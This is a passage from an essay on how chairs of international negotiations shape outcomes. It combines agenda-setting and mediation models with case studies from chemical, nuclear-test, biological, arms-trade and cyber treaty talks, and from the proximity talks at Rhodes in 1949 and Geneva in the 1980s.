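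The Community was also small, with six members at first, and their leaders and ministers met often. A government that wanted to know what the other five would accept could ask them. No government can easily do that at a conference with 190 delegations, so a chair who has spoken to most of them can offer information that governments lack. The Community's experience therefore does not show that a chair is redundant at a conference of that size.

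Moravcsik's criticism of other research is harder to dismiss. Scholars often pick a successful negotiation, find an energetic leader in it (he mentions Tommy Koh at the Law of the Sea conference) and credit the leader without asking whether someone else would have done the same job. Blavoukos and Bourantonis avoid part of this problem by including failures. But they chose only cases with active chairs, so they can't show what would have happened under a passive one.

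Joanna Depledge, who worked for the UN climate secretariat before studying the talks, treats the way they are run, including the chair's choice of meetings and texts, as an influence on their results in *The Organization of Global Negotiations* (2005). In *A Special Relationship* (2007), she describes chairs and the secretariat as dependent on each other. The secretariat's staff know the history and the delegations but have little authority to make proposals in their own name. A chair has that authority but serves only temporarily and needs the staff's help. Staff whom governments would otherwise ignore may therefore have some influence through a chair's text.

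The evidence suggests that chairs have a modest influence. They probably matter most when many parties can't easily talk to each other, and least when the outcome depends on two or three powers that can.

### The limit set by the least willing state

Even a chair with complete control of the text can go only as far as the states that must accept it will allow. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a similar situation, in which an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. Voters will accept a bigger budget than they want if rejecting it would leave them with something worse.

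To apply this to a treaty, put the strength of the text on a scale where 0 is the status quo. Each state has an ideal strength, x, and dislikes a text more the further it is from x. If the talks fail, the state is left with the status quo and also loses c because others blame it. It will accept a text of strength y if

|y − x| ≤ |x| + c.

When x is positive, y can therefore be at most 2x + c. For example, a state whose ideal is 4 is as far from the status quo as it is from a text of strength 8, so without any blame, 8 is the most it will accept. When x is negative, the state wants weaker rules than there are now, and y can be at most c.

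Now take five states with ideals of 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9.

| State's ideal | Strongest text it accepts, c = 0 | Strongest text it accepts, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 9 | 18 | 21 |

Suppose the chair wants the strongest text she can get and there is no blame. Under a simple majority rule, she needs three of the five states and can reach 10. Under a two-thirds rule, she needs four and can reach 8. Under consensus, she needs all five and can reach only 2.

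All five states would prefer 9 to the majority result of 10, but the chair can still get 10 because they cannot amend her text. If they could amend it by majority vote, they would end up at 5, the ideal of the state in the middle. Much of a chair's power under majority voting therefore comes from being able to make a final offer.

Under consensus, controlling the draft gives the chair little influence over the outcome. No text above 2 can pass, and all five states would want to strengthen any text below 1, so an ambitious chair and a timid one would both end up with a text between 1 and 2. This result is close to Moravcsik's view that leaders don't change much, even though the model gives the chair full control of drafting.

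The chair can get a stronger text adopted if states fear being blamed for failure. If every state would lose c = 3 from failure, the strongest text possible under consensus rises from 2 to 5. But only the least willing state's fear of blame matters. If that state would lose nothing, the limit stays at 2, even if the other four would each lose 3. A chair who tells the world that failure would be a disaster may frighten only the states that already wanted a treaty. The superpowers did better in 1968 because their deadline put the blame on the states they needed to persuade.

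The state whose ideal is 1 accepts a text of strength 5 only to avoid being blamed for wrecking the talks. It would rather have no treaty, so it may not try very hard to carry this one out.

If that state is replaced by one whose ideal is −2, a majority could still adopt a text of strength 10, since the other four states haven't changed. Under consensus, nothing can pass unless failure would hurt the new state, and with c = 3 the strongest text that can pass has strength 3. If Colombia was right that a few states at the plastics talks did not want an agreement, the chair there faced this problem.

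The model leaves out some things that matter in practice. It has only one issue, so nobody can win over the least willing state by conceding something on another issue, the way country A made a concession on trade in the earlier example about inspections.

The model also assumes that the chair knows every state's ideal. Suppose she thinks the least willing state's ideal is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A text of strength 2 would certainly pass. A text of strength 6 would pass only if the ideal is 3, so its average strength is 3, counting failure as 0. A chair who cared only about the average would choose the stronger text, and half the time the talks would collapse even though a deal was possible. Better information would help her avoid this, but the least willing state has a reason to pretend its ideal is lower than it is.

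Finally, the model doesn't let states that want a strong text move to another forum, which real states can sometimes do to escape a veto.

### Whether a biased chair can be believed

A chair's neutrality makes delegations more willing to confide in her, but it can also make them less willing to believe her. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) shows why with a model of a mediator who warns one side that the other will fight unless given a concession.

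In a simplified example, state A wants to keep a clause worth 30 points to it, but would lose 100 points if the talks failed. The chair has a better idea than A of whether state B will block the text if the clause stays in. B will accept the text if A drops the clause.

Suppose the chair cares only about reaching an agreement. She will tell A to drop the clause whether she thinks the chance that B will block is 80 percent or 20 percent, because dropping it makes agreement more likely in both cases. Her advice therefore gives A no information about how likely B is to block.

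A chair who shares A's preferences would behave differently. If the risk is 20 percent, the expected loss from keeping the clause is 20 points, less than the 30 it is worth, so she would tell A to keep it. If the risk is 80 percent, the expected loss is 80 points, so she would tell A to give it up. A can believe this warning because she would have preferred not to give it. But a chair who valued the clause at 90 points would tell A to keep it in both cases, so A could not learn anything about the risk from her advice.

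Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the Argentine leader did not believe it. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, visited the country's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, who then accepted NATO's terms. Russians involved recalled warning him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Kydd thinks Milosevic believed the warning because Russia was on his side. By then, however, the bombing had also given Milosevic plenty of evidence that NATO was serious, which makes the second case less convincing.

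In the *Biased Mediation* model, parties accept a mediator whose bias isn't too strong, and that mediator does as well as a neutral one but no better. Kydd doubts that a mediator can get honest answers, because a state that would bluff to its opponent has the same reason to bluff to the mediator. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested this in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* with pairs of people who had to divide a resource and knew only their own strength. Messages sent through a mediator were significantly more sincere. This supports Tallberg's claim that a broker can learn things the parties won't tell each other, though people in a laboratory have less to lose than governments.

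A conference chair can't simply take Kydd's advice and be biased, because siding with one delegation means siding against others, but she may have better options. In Kydd's model the mediator gives one piece of advice, whereas a chair talks to the same delegates for weeks and has a reason to be honest, because they may catch her if she exaggerates. She can also share the job with people from opposing camps. A co-chair from a developing country might convince other developing countries that the rich states really have reached their limit, and a co-chair from a rich country could do the same on the other side.

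### When the room stops trusting the chair

Being close to one side may help a chair deliver a private warning, but it is much more dangerous when she writes a text for everyone. Tallberg describes a rival theory to his own, in which a chair's authority depends on others seeing her as legitimate, and she can easily destroy it by breaking the norm of impartiality. Some experimental evidence suggests that people give a chair more deference than the rules require. Granic and Wagner (2019), in *Where Power Resides in Committees*, found that the chair of a small committee, who had the right to break ties, controlled results more than rational-choice theory predicts. A chair can't rely on this deference once delegates think she is misusing the office.

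Engo lost that kind of trust in 1977. An informal group under Jens Evensen of Norway had produced a compromise on seabed mining that both industrial and developing countries had accepted as a basis for negotiation. Engo let the eight-week session end without a text, then circulated one that changed core parts of the compromise. The United States expressed doubts about going on with the conference. Blavoukos and Bourantonis think he was trying to revive the hard line of the most militant developing countries, although they infer this largely from Cameroon's position in the bloc. They treat the rule that ended individual control of the texts as a response to what he did.

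Razali's mistake was different. The first two stages of his three-stage plan for the Security Council would have settled the formula for reform and chosen five new permanent members. Changing the UN Charter needs the votes of two-thirds of all UN members, but Razali proposed that these two stages should need only two-thirds of those present and voting, which is easier to reach. The existing permanent members supported this, as did likely candidates such as Germany, Japan, Brazil and India.

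The Non-Aligned Movement did not support Razali's plan, even though many of its members had individually favoured something similar. The plan would have given permanent seats to a few developing countries, and the movement feared a fight over which ones. Pakistan, Argentina and Mexico, which had regional rivals among the candidates, were especially hostile. They could attack Razali's conduct as well as his plan. As chair, he controlled only procedure, but by presenting the plan in that role he had implied that it was the middle ground. The plan also matched the Malaysian government's position. Because the working group decided by consensus, this opposition was enough to block it.

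The American and Soviet co-chairs lost the committee's support more slowly. In the 1970s the non-aligned states became more assertive and wanted the committee to deal with nuclear disarmament, which the superpowers kept off its agenda. The non-aligned states accused the co-chairs of using the office for their own political interests and demanded that it be abolished. In 1978 a rotating chair replaced the co-chairs.

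## Chair's texts in arms control and cyber talks

In five major security negotiations between 1992 and 2025, a chair wrote a compromise text after talks stalled. States adopted the texts on chemical weapons and cyber security by consensus. A few governments blocked the texts on nuclear testing and the arms trade, and supporters took both to the UN General Assembly. States abandoned the text on biological weapons.

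### Chemical weapons, 1992

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva succeeded a committee that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. In 1992 it had 39 members and decided by consensus. It and its predecessors had discussed a ban on chemical weapons since 1961 and had been formally negotiating one since 1983. The members' shared draft ran to at least 220 pages, according to McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, but still left major questions open.

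Delegates disagreed about challenge inspections, in which one state demands a search of a site in another at short notice, and about how far inspectors should look into the ordinary chemical industry. Developing countries wanted an end to the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal club of 22 mostly Western states that restricted trade in chemicals useful for weapons. In February 1992 Russia's foreign minister told the conference that his country might not be able to destroy its stockpile in ten years, a deadline everyone had long accepted.

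On 19 March, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, tabled the first complete compromise, a draft convention that kept all the agreed language and proposed an answer to every open question. The United States welcomed the draft even though it differed from US positions on several important issues, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline*. McCormack says the talks would not have finished in 1992 without the draft. That is hard to know. His article openly concentrates on Australia's contribution, and the General Assembly had already urged the conference to finish that year.

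The committee's chair, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, issued a working paper in May and reorganised the talks in June. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992), one ambassador then ran the negotiation on each dispute, and other delegates served as "main advocates". A British ambassador, for example, led the talks on challenge inspections, with Pakistan and France as advocates. Tibor Tóth of Hungary and Roberto García Moritán of Argentina each ran one of these groups, and both later chaired other negotiations. Von Wagner issued a complete draft on 22 June.

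He explained his choices four days later in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He wrote that on most matters he only had to record what the committee had agreed or nearly agreed. He devised his own solutions on four subjects: part of the industry inspections, some details of challenge inspections, export controls, and the lists of chemicals.

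Russia's deadline for destroying its chemical weapons required careful drafting. Extending the deadline for everyone would have alarmed states that feared chemical weapons, but Russia might not ratify a treaty it expected to break. Von Wagner sent Moscow a list of questions about its difficulties but had to issue the draft before it replied. The compromise kept the ten-year limit but let a state start destruction slowly and speed up later. A state that was going to miss an intermediate target could ask the new organisation's Executive Council to move that target alone. If it could not finish in ten years, it had to apply for an extension by the end of the ninth year. All the parties would then decide, and the state would have to report every three months instead of once a year.

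An Iranian expert, Amir Saghafinia, had helped develop this compromise as one of the chair's assistants. Iran still criticised it and said that he had acted in an independent capacity.

The United States accepted the June draft on 23 July, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The next day 14 developing countries proposed joint amendments. Von Wagner offered a package of changes on 7 August and issued a revised draft three days later. He said that the division of seats on the Executive Council left everybody "equally unhappy". Iran replied that a European state had more than a 20 percent chance of a seat, while an Asian state had less than a 10 percent chance.

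Other delegations objected to the draft's substance or to how he had run the talks. Mexico supported the draft but complained that real negotiation had stopped once the second version appeared. China said it still had to consider whether to sign. Russia said the draft would require it to pay 450 million dollars in inspection costs, and that it could not agree to the text as presented.

Yet China, Egypt and Iran said they would let the committee send the draft to the full conference, without endorsing its contents. The conference reached agreement on 3 September, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992). Representatives of 130 states attended the signing ceremony in Paris the following January.

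The convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties in 2026, including China, Iran and Russia. Egypt never signed. The final text allowed extensions only until 2012, but both large possessors finished destroying their declared stockpiles later, Russia in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

### The nuclear test ban, 1996

In 1994 the same conference began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear explosions. By early 1996 its draft contained more than a thousand brackets. China wanted an exception for "peaceful" explosions, India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and governments disagreed about who could order an inspection.

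Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the committee that year, issued a clean draft in May and revised it in June and August. It banned every nuclear explosion, however small, and left out India's timetable. A worldwide network of sensors would monitor for tests. If the sensors or a government's own intelligence detected something suspicious, the treaty organisation's 51-member council could order an on-site inspection. Ramaker's last version required 30 votes for this, a compromise the United States and China had worked out. A simple majority would have been 26 votes, and the two-thirds majority that China wanted would have been 34.

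The five recognised nuclear powers were then ready to accept the text, but India objected that the treaty would let them keep their arsenals and go on improving them in laboratories while closing off testing for everyone else. It also objected to a clause that required India's ratification for the treaty to take effect. In August, India blocked the committee from adopting the text and the conference from sending it to New York.

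Australia took the draft to the General Assembly instead. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan did the same a few weeks later.

### A treaty that never entered into force

Nearly 180 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force in 2026 because Article XIV, the clause India objected to, requires 44 named states to all ratify it. They are the states that took part in the conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors.

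Russia, China and Britain had pressed for a clause that would cover India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those countries remained free to test. Without these three, the ban would have missed several of the states most likely to test, but making it depend on them let each one block it for everyone.

Requiring a long list of states to ratify is risky even if each one is likely to do so. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. At 99 percent each, it is still only 64 percent. In practice, states' decisions affect one another, which probably lowers the odds further in this case. Pakistan has long looked to India before deciding, and China has had little reason to ratify before the United States.

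Nine of the 44 ratifications that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs to enter into force are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The parties can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they can't waive the requirement.

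The chemical weapons convention needed ratification by any 65 states. The 65th ratified in October 1996, so the convention was due to take effect in April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. A state outside the convention would have had no say in setting up the inspectorate, and its chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions. The Senate gave its consent in April, and the United States ratified four days before the convention took effect. Under the test ban treaty, a hesitant government whose ratification is required can wait, because the treaty cannot take effect without it.

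Delegates tend to leave entry-into-force clauses until late, because they want to know what a treaty contains before deciding whose participation it needs. Ramaker had to find a rule with little time and few concessions left to trade. The General Assembly could override India's veto on adopting the treaty, but the text it adopted gave India and 43 other countries each a veto over its entry into force.

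Adoption still had some effect. A preparatory organisation runs the monitoring network, and only North Korea has carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. In 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol that would add them. Verifying a ban on biological weapons is harder than verifying one on nuclear tests, since a vaccine plant may use much the same equipment as a weapons plant, and a small team can destroy a culture quickly. By 2001, the negotiators had a long rolling text with many brackets. They disagreed about visits to ordinary laboratories and, as in the chemical talks, about export controls.

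Tóth, the chair, circulated a composite text of about 200 pages at the end of March. He kept the agreed language and wrote compromises where states had not agreed. Under the text, states would declare their most relevant facilities, receive occasional visits, and accept investigations if another party accused them of a breach.

Many delegations were willing to work from his draft, although some developing countries wanted the rolling text to remain the formal basis. On 25 July the United States rejected both the composite text and the approach behind it. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. He said no redrafting could solve this.

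The negotiators never adopted the text. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending their mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year. In 2022 the parties set up another working group, whose subjects include verification, but the convention still has no inspection system in 2026.

Tóth's draft may have ended the talks sooner by making governments decide whether they wanted a protocol at all, which they could put off while the text was full of brackets. The new US administration, which had taken office in January, now had a complete proposal to accept or refuse. More months of bargaining would probably not have changed its answer.

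### The arms trade, 2012 and 2013

Governments met in New York in July 2012 to write the first global treaty on trade in conventional weapons, again under a consensus rule. They disagreed about whether to include ammunition and when the risk of human rights abuses should stop a sale. The chair, García Moritán, did not present a complete draft until 24 July, three days before the conference ended. He revised it two days later. On the last day the United States said it needed more time, and Russia and several other states agreed.

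The General Assembly then called a second conference for March 2013 and told it to start from García Moritán's last draft. His text had failed, but it had settled much of the structure and wording. Peter Woolcott of Australia, the new chair, had only nine working days. He issued three drafts, and the last won over the United States, but Iran, North Korea and Syria objected on the final day.

Five days later, supporters brought Woolcott's text to the General Assembly. The vote was 154 in favour and 3 against, with 23 abstentions, including Russia, China and India. The treaty required ratification by any 50 states and entered into force in December 2014. As of 2026, it has more than 110 parties, including China, which joined in 2020, but not Russia or India. The United States, the largest exporter, signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

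The treaty has no inspectors. Each party runs its own export controls, assesses the risk of each sale, and reports to the others once a year.

### How a change of forum works

A state's veto in one conference does not bind the General Assembly, where any UN member can submit a resolution with a treaty text attached, without the conference's approval. In 1996 Belgium circulated Ramaker's draft as its own paper because the conference had not adopted it, and Australia then wrote the resolution that brought the draft to the General Assembly.

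In the General Assembly, important decisions on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count as votes. In 1996, 161 states voted yes or no, so 108 yes votes would have been enough, and in 2013 the threshold was 105 out of 157. A government that dislikes a text but doesn't want to be blamed for defeating it can therefore abstain without affecting the result. The Assembly's vote only adopts the text, and each state still has to ratify it.

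A veto preserves the status quo if the text's supporters then give up. If they take the text to the Assembly instead, the objector ends up with a treaty that it hasn't joined and can no longer influence. A state that expects this has a reason to bargain earlier. The least willing state therefore no longer limits what a chair can get adopted, as it did in the earlier model.

A chair's text is useful even when the conference rejects it, because it gives the majority a complete text to adopt elsewhere. If supporters arrived with disputed passages still in brackets, they would have to reopen the negotiation among the whole UN membership.

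Changing the forum also has a drawback, because the objectors remain free to do what the treaty forbids and don't contribute money, information or access for inspectors. How much this matters depends on which states object. North Korea and Syria account for a small part of the world's legal arms exports, so their absence damages the arms trade treaty less than the absence of the United States or Russia does. India's absence was far more serious for a treaty meant to stop nuclear tests everywhere.

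Supporters of the biological weapons protocol could, in principle, have taken Tóth's text to the Assembly. But without the United States, inspections would have missed its very large biotechnology industry and the biggest biodefence programme, and the other parties would have had to bear the costs. Some governments may also have hoped that Washington would return to the talks.

Repeated changes of forum could make governments less willing to negotiate by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament has produced no treaty since the test ban. Its members have also disagreed for decades about what to negotiate next, so the 1996 vote alone does not explain the lack of treaties.

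### Cyber security, 2025

The General Assembly can also split a subject between two groups. In 2018 it set up one group on cyber security proposed by Russia and another proposed by the United States. The negotiators in 2025 wanted a single permanent body to replace such temporary groups. They worked in an open-ended working group, which all UN members could join, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. The group had been meeting since 2021 and decided by consensus.

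Western governments wanted the new body to help states apply 11 voluntary norms from 2015, while Russia, Iran and others wanted it to work towards a binding treaty. The two sides also disagreed about how existing law applies to cyber operations and whether a single government should be able to bar a private organisation from the meetings.

Gafoor issued a "Zero Draft" and two revisions before the final text. When delegates discussed the first revision on 7 July 2025, they mostly asked him to keep the passages they liked and delete the others. According to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), he warned that adding up everyone's preferences would not produce convergence. He invited anyone who had a complete second revision to share it.

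Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the drafts.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Use of technology | For "exclusively peaceful purposes" | "Exclusively" removed; mention of international law added |
| Use of force | A test for when a cyber operation counts as force | No test |
| Checklist for applying the norms | Adopt it | Continue discussing it |
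| Working groups of the new body | Three, including one on international law | Two, on specific challenges and on capacity building |

Gafoor got most of his agreement by deleting or postponing disputed proposals. Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted the test for force removed, and Russia and Iran opposed adopting the checklist. The United States opposed the group on international law because some states planned to use it to promote a treaty. African and Arab states got neither that group nor the fund they wanted to help poorer countries improve their cyber defences.

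The chair combined competing proposals for the new body's name. France wanted it to mention responsible state behaviour, while Russia and Iran preferred the wording in the existing group's title. The official name includes both ideas and runs to 25 words in English. Most people call the body the Global Mechanism.

Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) argues that states gave up too much to reach consensus. It says the chair removed earlier language that reaffirmed the applicability of international law. This seems too strong, since Digital Watch reports that the final text reaffirms the UN Charter and the ban on the use of force. But the final text omits humanitarian law, human rights law, and a Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians that many delegations wanted to cite. Global Partners Digital is right that the negotiators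 lost much of what five years of discussion had clarified.

Gafoor issued the final text overnight before the session's last day, 11 July. Digital Watch's second transcript from the session, also titled *Agenda item 5* (2025), shows him apologising for the delay and declining to reopen the text, saying that any amendment would bring a counter-request. India, Vanuatu and Tunisia (for the Arab Group) spoke in support, though Tunisia recorded reservations. Gafoor then asked for objections and heard none. The United States afterwards dissociated itself from the paragraphs on gender and the UN's development goals.

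Some of the postponed disputes returned almost immediately. The Global Mechanism held its first organisational session in March 2026 and decided to take all decisions by consensus. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that states couldn't agree on an agenda or on who would lead the working groups. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, held consultations, and states adopted the agenda without objection on the first day of the July session. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* adds that Nicaragua and Venezuela still objected to López naming the working group leaders herself.

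Gafoor's compromise on private organisations has worked less well. A single state can object to an organisation without giving a reason. The chair can then consult for up to three months but can't force a decision. States blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026 (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026, *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*). Russia objected to 43. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that Russia considered some applicants politically biased, and that European states had also turned down some Russian organisations. It also reports that delegates in July were still divided over whether new rules should be binding.

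### Comparing the cases

| Talks | What was settled before the chair's text | Main military powers | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Most articles | The US and Russia wanted a ban | Routine and challenge inspections | Consensus; in force |
| Test ban | Much of the monitoring system | Five nuclear powers accepted; India refused | Sensors and inspections | Assembly vote; not in force |
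| Biological weapons | Some agreed language; key disputes open | The US refused | Declarations, visits and investigations | Abandoned |
| Arms trade | Little in 2012; a complete draft by 2013 | The US voted yes in 2013; Russia and China abstained | National reports | Assembly vote; in force |
| Cyber security | An outline of the new body | All accepted a modest text | None | Consensus; not a treaty |

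Chairs did best when much of the work was already done. Von Wagner could reuse years of agreed wording. Gafoor could build on three annual reports, and states had agreed on an outline of the new body before the last session of the talks. The two arms trade conferences can be compared more closely because they had the same subject and consensus rule. Woolcott started from a complete draft and got the United States to accept a text in nine days, which García Moritán had not managed in four weeks. But the US election of November 2012 fell between the two conferences, so the better starting point may not explain the change.

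The results match the attitude of the main powers more closely than the experience of the chair. The United States supported the chemical weapons text and rejected the one on biological weapons, even though Tóth, who chaired the biological talks, was also experienced and had been through the chemical talks. India's refusal did not stop the General Assembly from adopting the test ban, but it helped keep the treaty out of force. The powers could all accept the cyber report partly because it required so little of them.

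Strict verification did not prevent agreement on a text. The Chemical Weapons Convention had the most intrusive inspections of the five, and it passed by consensus. It probably matters more whether the states with the most to hide, or the most legitimate secrets to protect, believe inspectors will find violations without exposing everything else. The United States came to believe this about chemical plants but not about biological laboratories.

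These cases don't prove that a chair's text, or any one condition, caused the result. They are famous negotiations with well-known chairs, not a random sample, and conferences where everybody ignored the chair's text are less likely to be included. The three yes-or-no conditions in the table can combine in eight ways, so five cases leave at least three combinations unobserved. The conditions also overlap, because when major powers want a treaty, their experts tend to settle more of it in advance.

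Another problem is that chairs often wait to write until agreement looks possible, as von Wagner did, so their texts tend to look successful. Measuring the effect of a chair's text would require comparing conferences that were equally close to agreement, some with such a text and some without.

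## Proximity talks and other ways of negotiating through the chair

To write a good compromise, a chair needs to know what each side would accept, but some governments won't tell their opponents that or even sit in a room with them. In proximity talks, the parties stay at one site but negotiate through an intermediary who moves between them. They may still meet later. Mediators in the 1995 Bosnian talks planned to bring the parties together once they seemed ready, according to Transitions Online's *A New Bosnia*.

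Several other formats also rely on an intermediary or a small private meeting.

| Format | Where the parties are | Who negotiates with whom |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity talks | One site, separate rooms | Each party with an intermediary, who carries offers |
| Shuttle diplomacy | Their own capitals | Each party with an intermediary, who travels between them |
| Secret back channel | Anywhere out of sight | The parties directly, or through go-betweens |
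| Confessional | The conference site | Each delegation alone with the chair |
| Friends of the chair | One small room | A few delegates picked by the chair, face to face |

Diplomats also use the broader term "good offices" for help from a third party. At the UN this can mean anything from full mediation to passing on one message, according to UNITAR's *A Manual for UN Mediators*, so it includes proximity talks.

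Proximity talks differ from a back channel mainly in secrecy. People usually know that proximity talks are happening, even if they don't know what the offers are. *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* (Pruitt, 2008) defines a back channel as secret communication between the leaders of opposing groups. In 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization held 12 secret sessions in Norway. Two professors stood in for the Israeli government at the first five, and officials led its delegation at the last seven.

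Confessionals can be part of proximity talks, but a chair can also hold them just to prepare a draft, without carrying any offers.

### One round of proximity talks

In the earlier example, country A wants to inspect sites in country B. Both would accept any number of inspections from six to ten a year, but A claims to need nine and B claims that seven is its limit.

The intermediary hears each country's position in a separate room and asks for the reasons behind it. A might fear that B could hide something between visits, while B might fear that inspectors will learn unrelated military secrets. Knowing these reasons lets her propose terms besides the number of visits. She asks A, "Would you accept eight visits if B let inspectors choose the dates?" She asks B, "Would you let inspectors choose the dates if A accepted eight visits and stayed out of two buildings?" She then has to check that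 A would accept leaving out the two buildings, so that both countries are answering about the same package.

She promises to disclose the answers only if both are yes.

| A's answer | B's answer | She announces | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A deal | B accepted | A accepted |
| Yes | No | No deal | B refused | Nothing about A |
| No | Yes | No deal | Nothing about B | A refused |
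| No | No | No deal | Nothing about B | Nothing about A |

A country that says no never learns that another country said yes. If A had offered eight directly to B, B could have treated eight as A's new opening position and pushed for seven. In talks through the chair, B doesn't hear about A's concession, so it can't take advantage of it.

The protection weakens if she keeps asking. Suppose B refuses eight and she comes back with seven. B can guess that A may be willing to go lower still, which gives it a reason to refuse seven too. An intermediary therefore has to limit the number of questions and convince both sides that the last one is final.

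Carmen Jarque, Clara Ponsatí and József Sákovics studied a formal version of this arrangement in *Mediation: Incomplete Information Bargaining with Filters* (2003). In their model, two parties who don't know each other's limits report concessions to a mediator, who acts as a filter by saying nothing until the offers are compatible. This lets a party make a small concession without revealing it to its opponent, who would otherwise have reason to wait for more because the concession suggests weakness.

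Compromise is not guaranteed in their model. There is always an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither party would gain by changing alone) in which both hold out for their best outcome until one gives in completely. Equilibria with intermediate agreements exist only under certain conditions. In a symmetrical case the researchers calculated, the equilibrium with no compromises was the least efficient, but among the others, those with fewer possible compromises were more efficient, perhaps because every extra step gives the parties another place to stop and wait.

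The mediator in this model never lies, leaks or makes her own proposals. Real intermediaries can do all three, so the theory applies best to carrying offers between parties and less well to the rest of what happened in the three cases below.

### Rhodes, 1949

In January 1949, Egypt and Israel sent delegations to the Greek island of Rhodes to negotiate an armistice after the first Arab-Israeli war. They stayed at the same hotel as Ralph Bunche, the UN's acting mediator. Bunche later said he had used Rhodes because it was the nearest neutral place (United Nations Conciliation Commission for Palestine, *Summary Record of the Thirty-Ninth Meeting*, 1949). The delegates repeatedly had to fly home for instructions because their governments never gave them full powers.

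The two sides at Rhodes met almost at once, although people often remember the negotiation as one in which they never met. Bunche saw each delegation separately on the first day and scheduled a joint meeting for the next afternoon, as he reported in his *Cablegram Dated 12 January 1949 from the Acting Mediator*. The delegates sat down together in the hotel ballroom and agreed on a six-point agenda within two days, according to Time's *Many Eyes, Many Motes*.

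The separate meetings mattered more once Bunche had a text. He and his staff drafted an armistice, and he discussed it with the two heads of delegation in turn, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Draft of Armistice Pact Submitted by U.N. Mediator to Israel and Egypt* (1949). The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (September 1969) records an account by Yitzhak Rabin, who was there as a young Israeli officer. He described three kinds of meeting: Bunche went between the delegations' rooms, the heads of delegation met informally with or without him, and formal joint sessions mostly confirmed what they had already agreed. The delegations signed the armistice on 24 February at their fifth formal joint meeting, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Simple Ceremony Marks Signing of Israeli Egyptian Armistice*.

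Bunche then held talks between Israel and its other neighbours. He told the Conciliation Commission that Arab delegations often arrived bitter and for some days didn't want to share a table, or even a room, with the Israelis. Once they met, he found their personal contacts very friendly. Separation helped most at the start, when it let angry delegations begin negotiating. An interviewee who described the talks from the Israeli side told PBS that Bunche's drafts also contained terms that neither side could have proposed or accepted from its rival.

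But Bunche couldn't make the parties accept his ideas. In the talks with Transjordan (now Jordan), Israel flatly rejected his plan to temporarily place parts of the Jerusalem area under UN supervision. He also offered a 15-point programme for handling problems under the armistice, but the parties accepted only one point, a special committee. Israeli sources claimed that the Transjordan talks on Rhodes were a formality because Israeli envoys had already worked out the armistice with King Abdullah in person (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Ready to Follow 1949 Rhodes Precedents in Negotiating with Arabs*).

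Historians disagree about how well Bunche did. Waage (2011), in *The Winner Takes All*, argues that Israel's military strength and its support from the US government and the UN secretary-general left him little room to manoeuvre and produced a biased agreement. *Ralph Bunche and the 1949 armistice agreements revisited* (2019) defends him as an objective and skilful mediator who prevented more fighting, which Israel would have won overwhelmingly. Both could be right, because a fair mediator can still produce terms that favour the side that won the war.

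### Geneva, 1982 to 1988

The talks on Afghanistan kept the parties apart much more strictly. Soviet troops had invaded in December 1979 to support a communist government, and Pakistan was helping the mujahideen rebels. Pakistan refused to recognise the Afghan government, so Diego Cordovez, a UN official from Ecuador, carried proposals between the two governments' delegations in Geneva.

At first, neither delegation would enter the UN's building while the other was inside. After two years they agreed to sit in separate rooms about 50 feet apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Nearly 6-Year Effort for Cordovez*. They never negotiated face to face. Over nearly six years, the proposed period for withdrawing Soviet troops fell from 43 months to nine.

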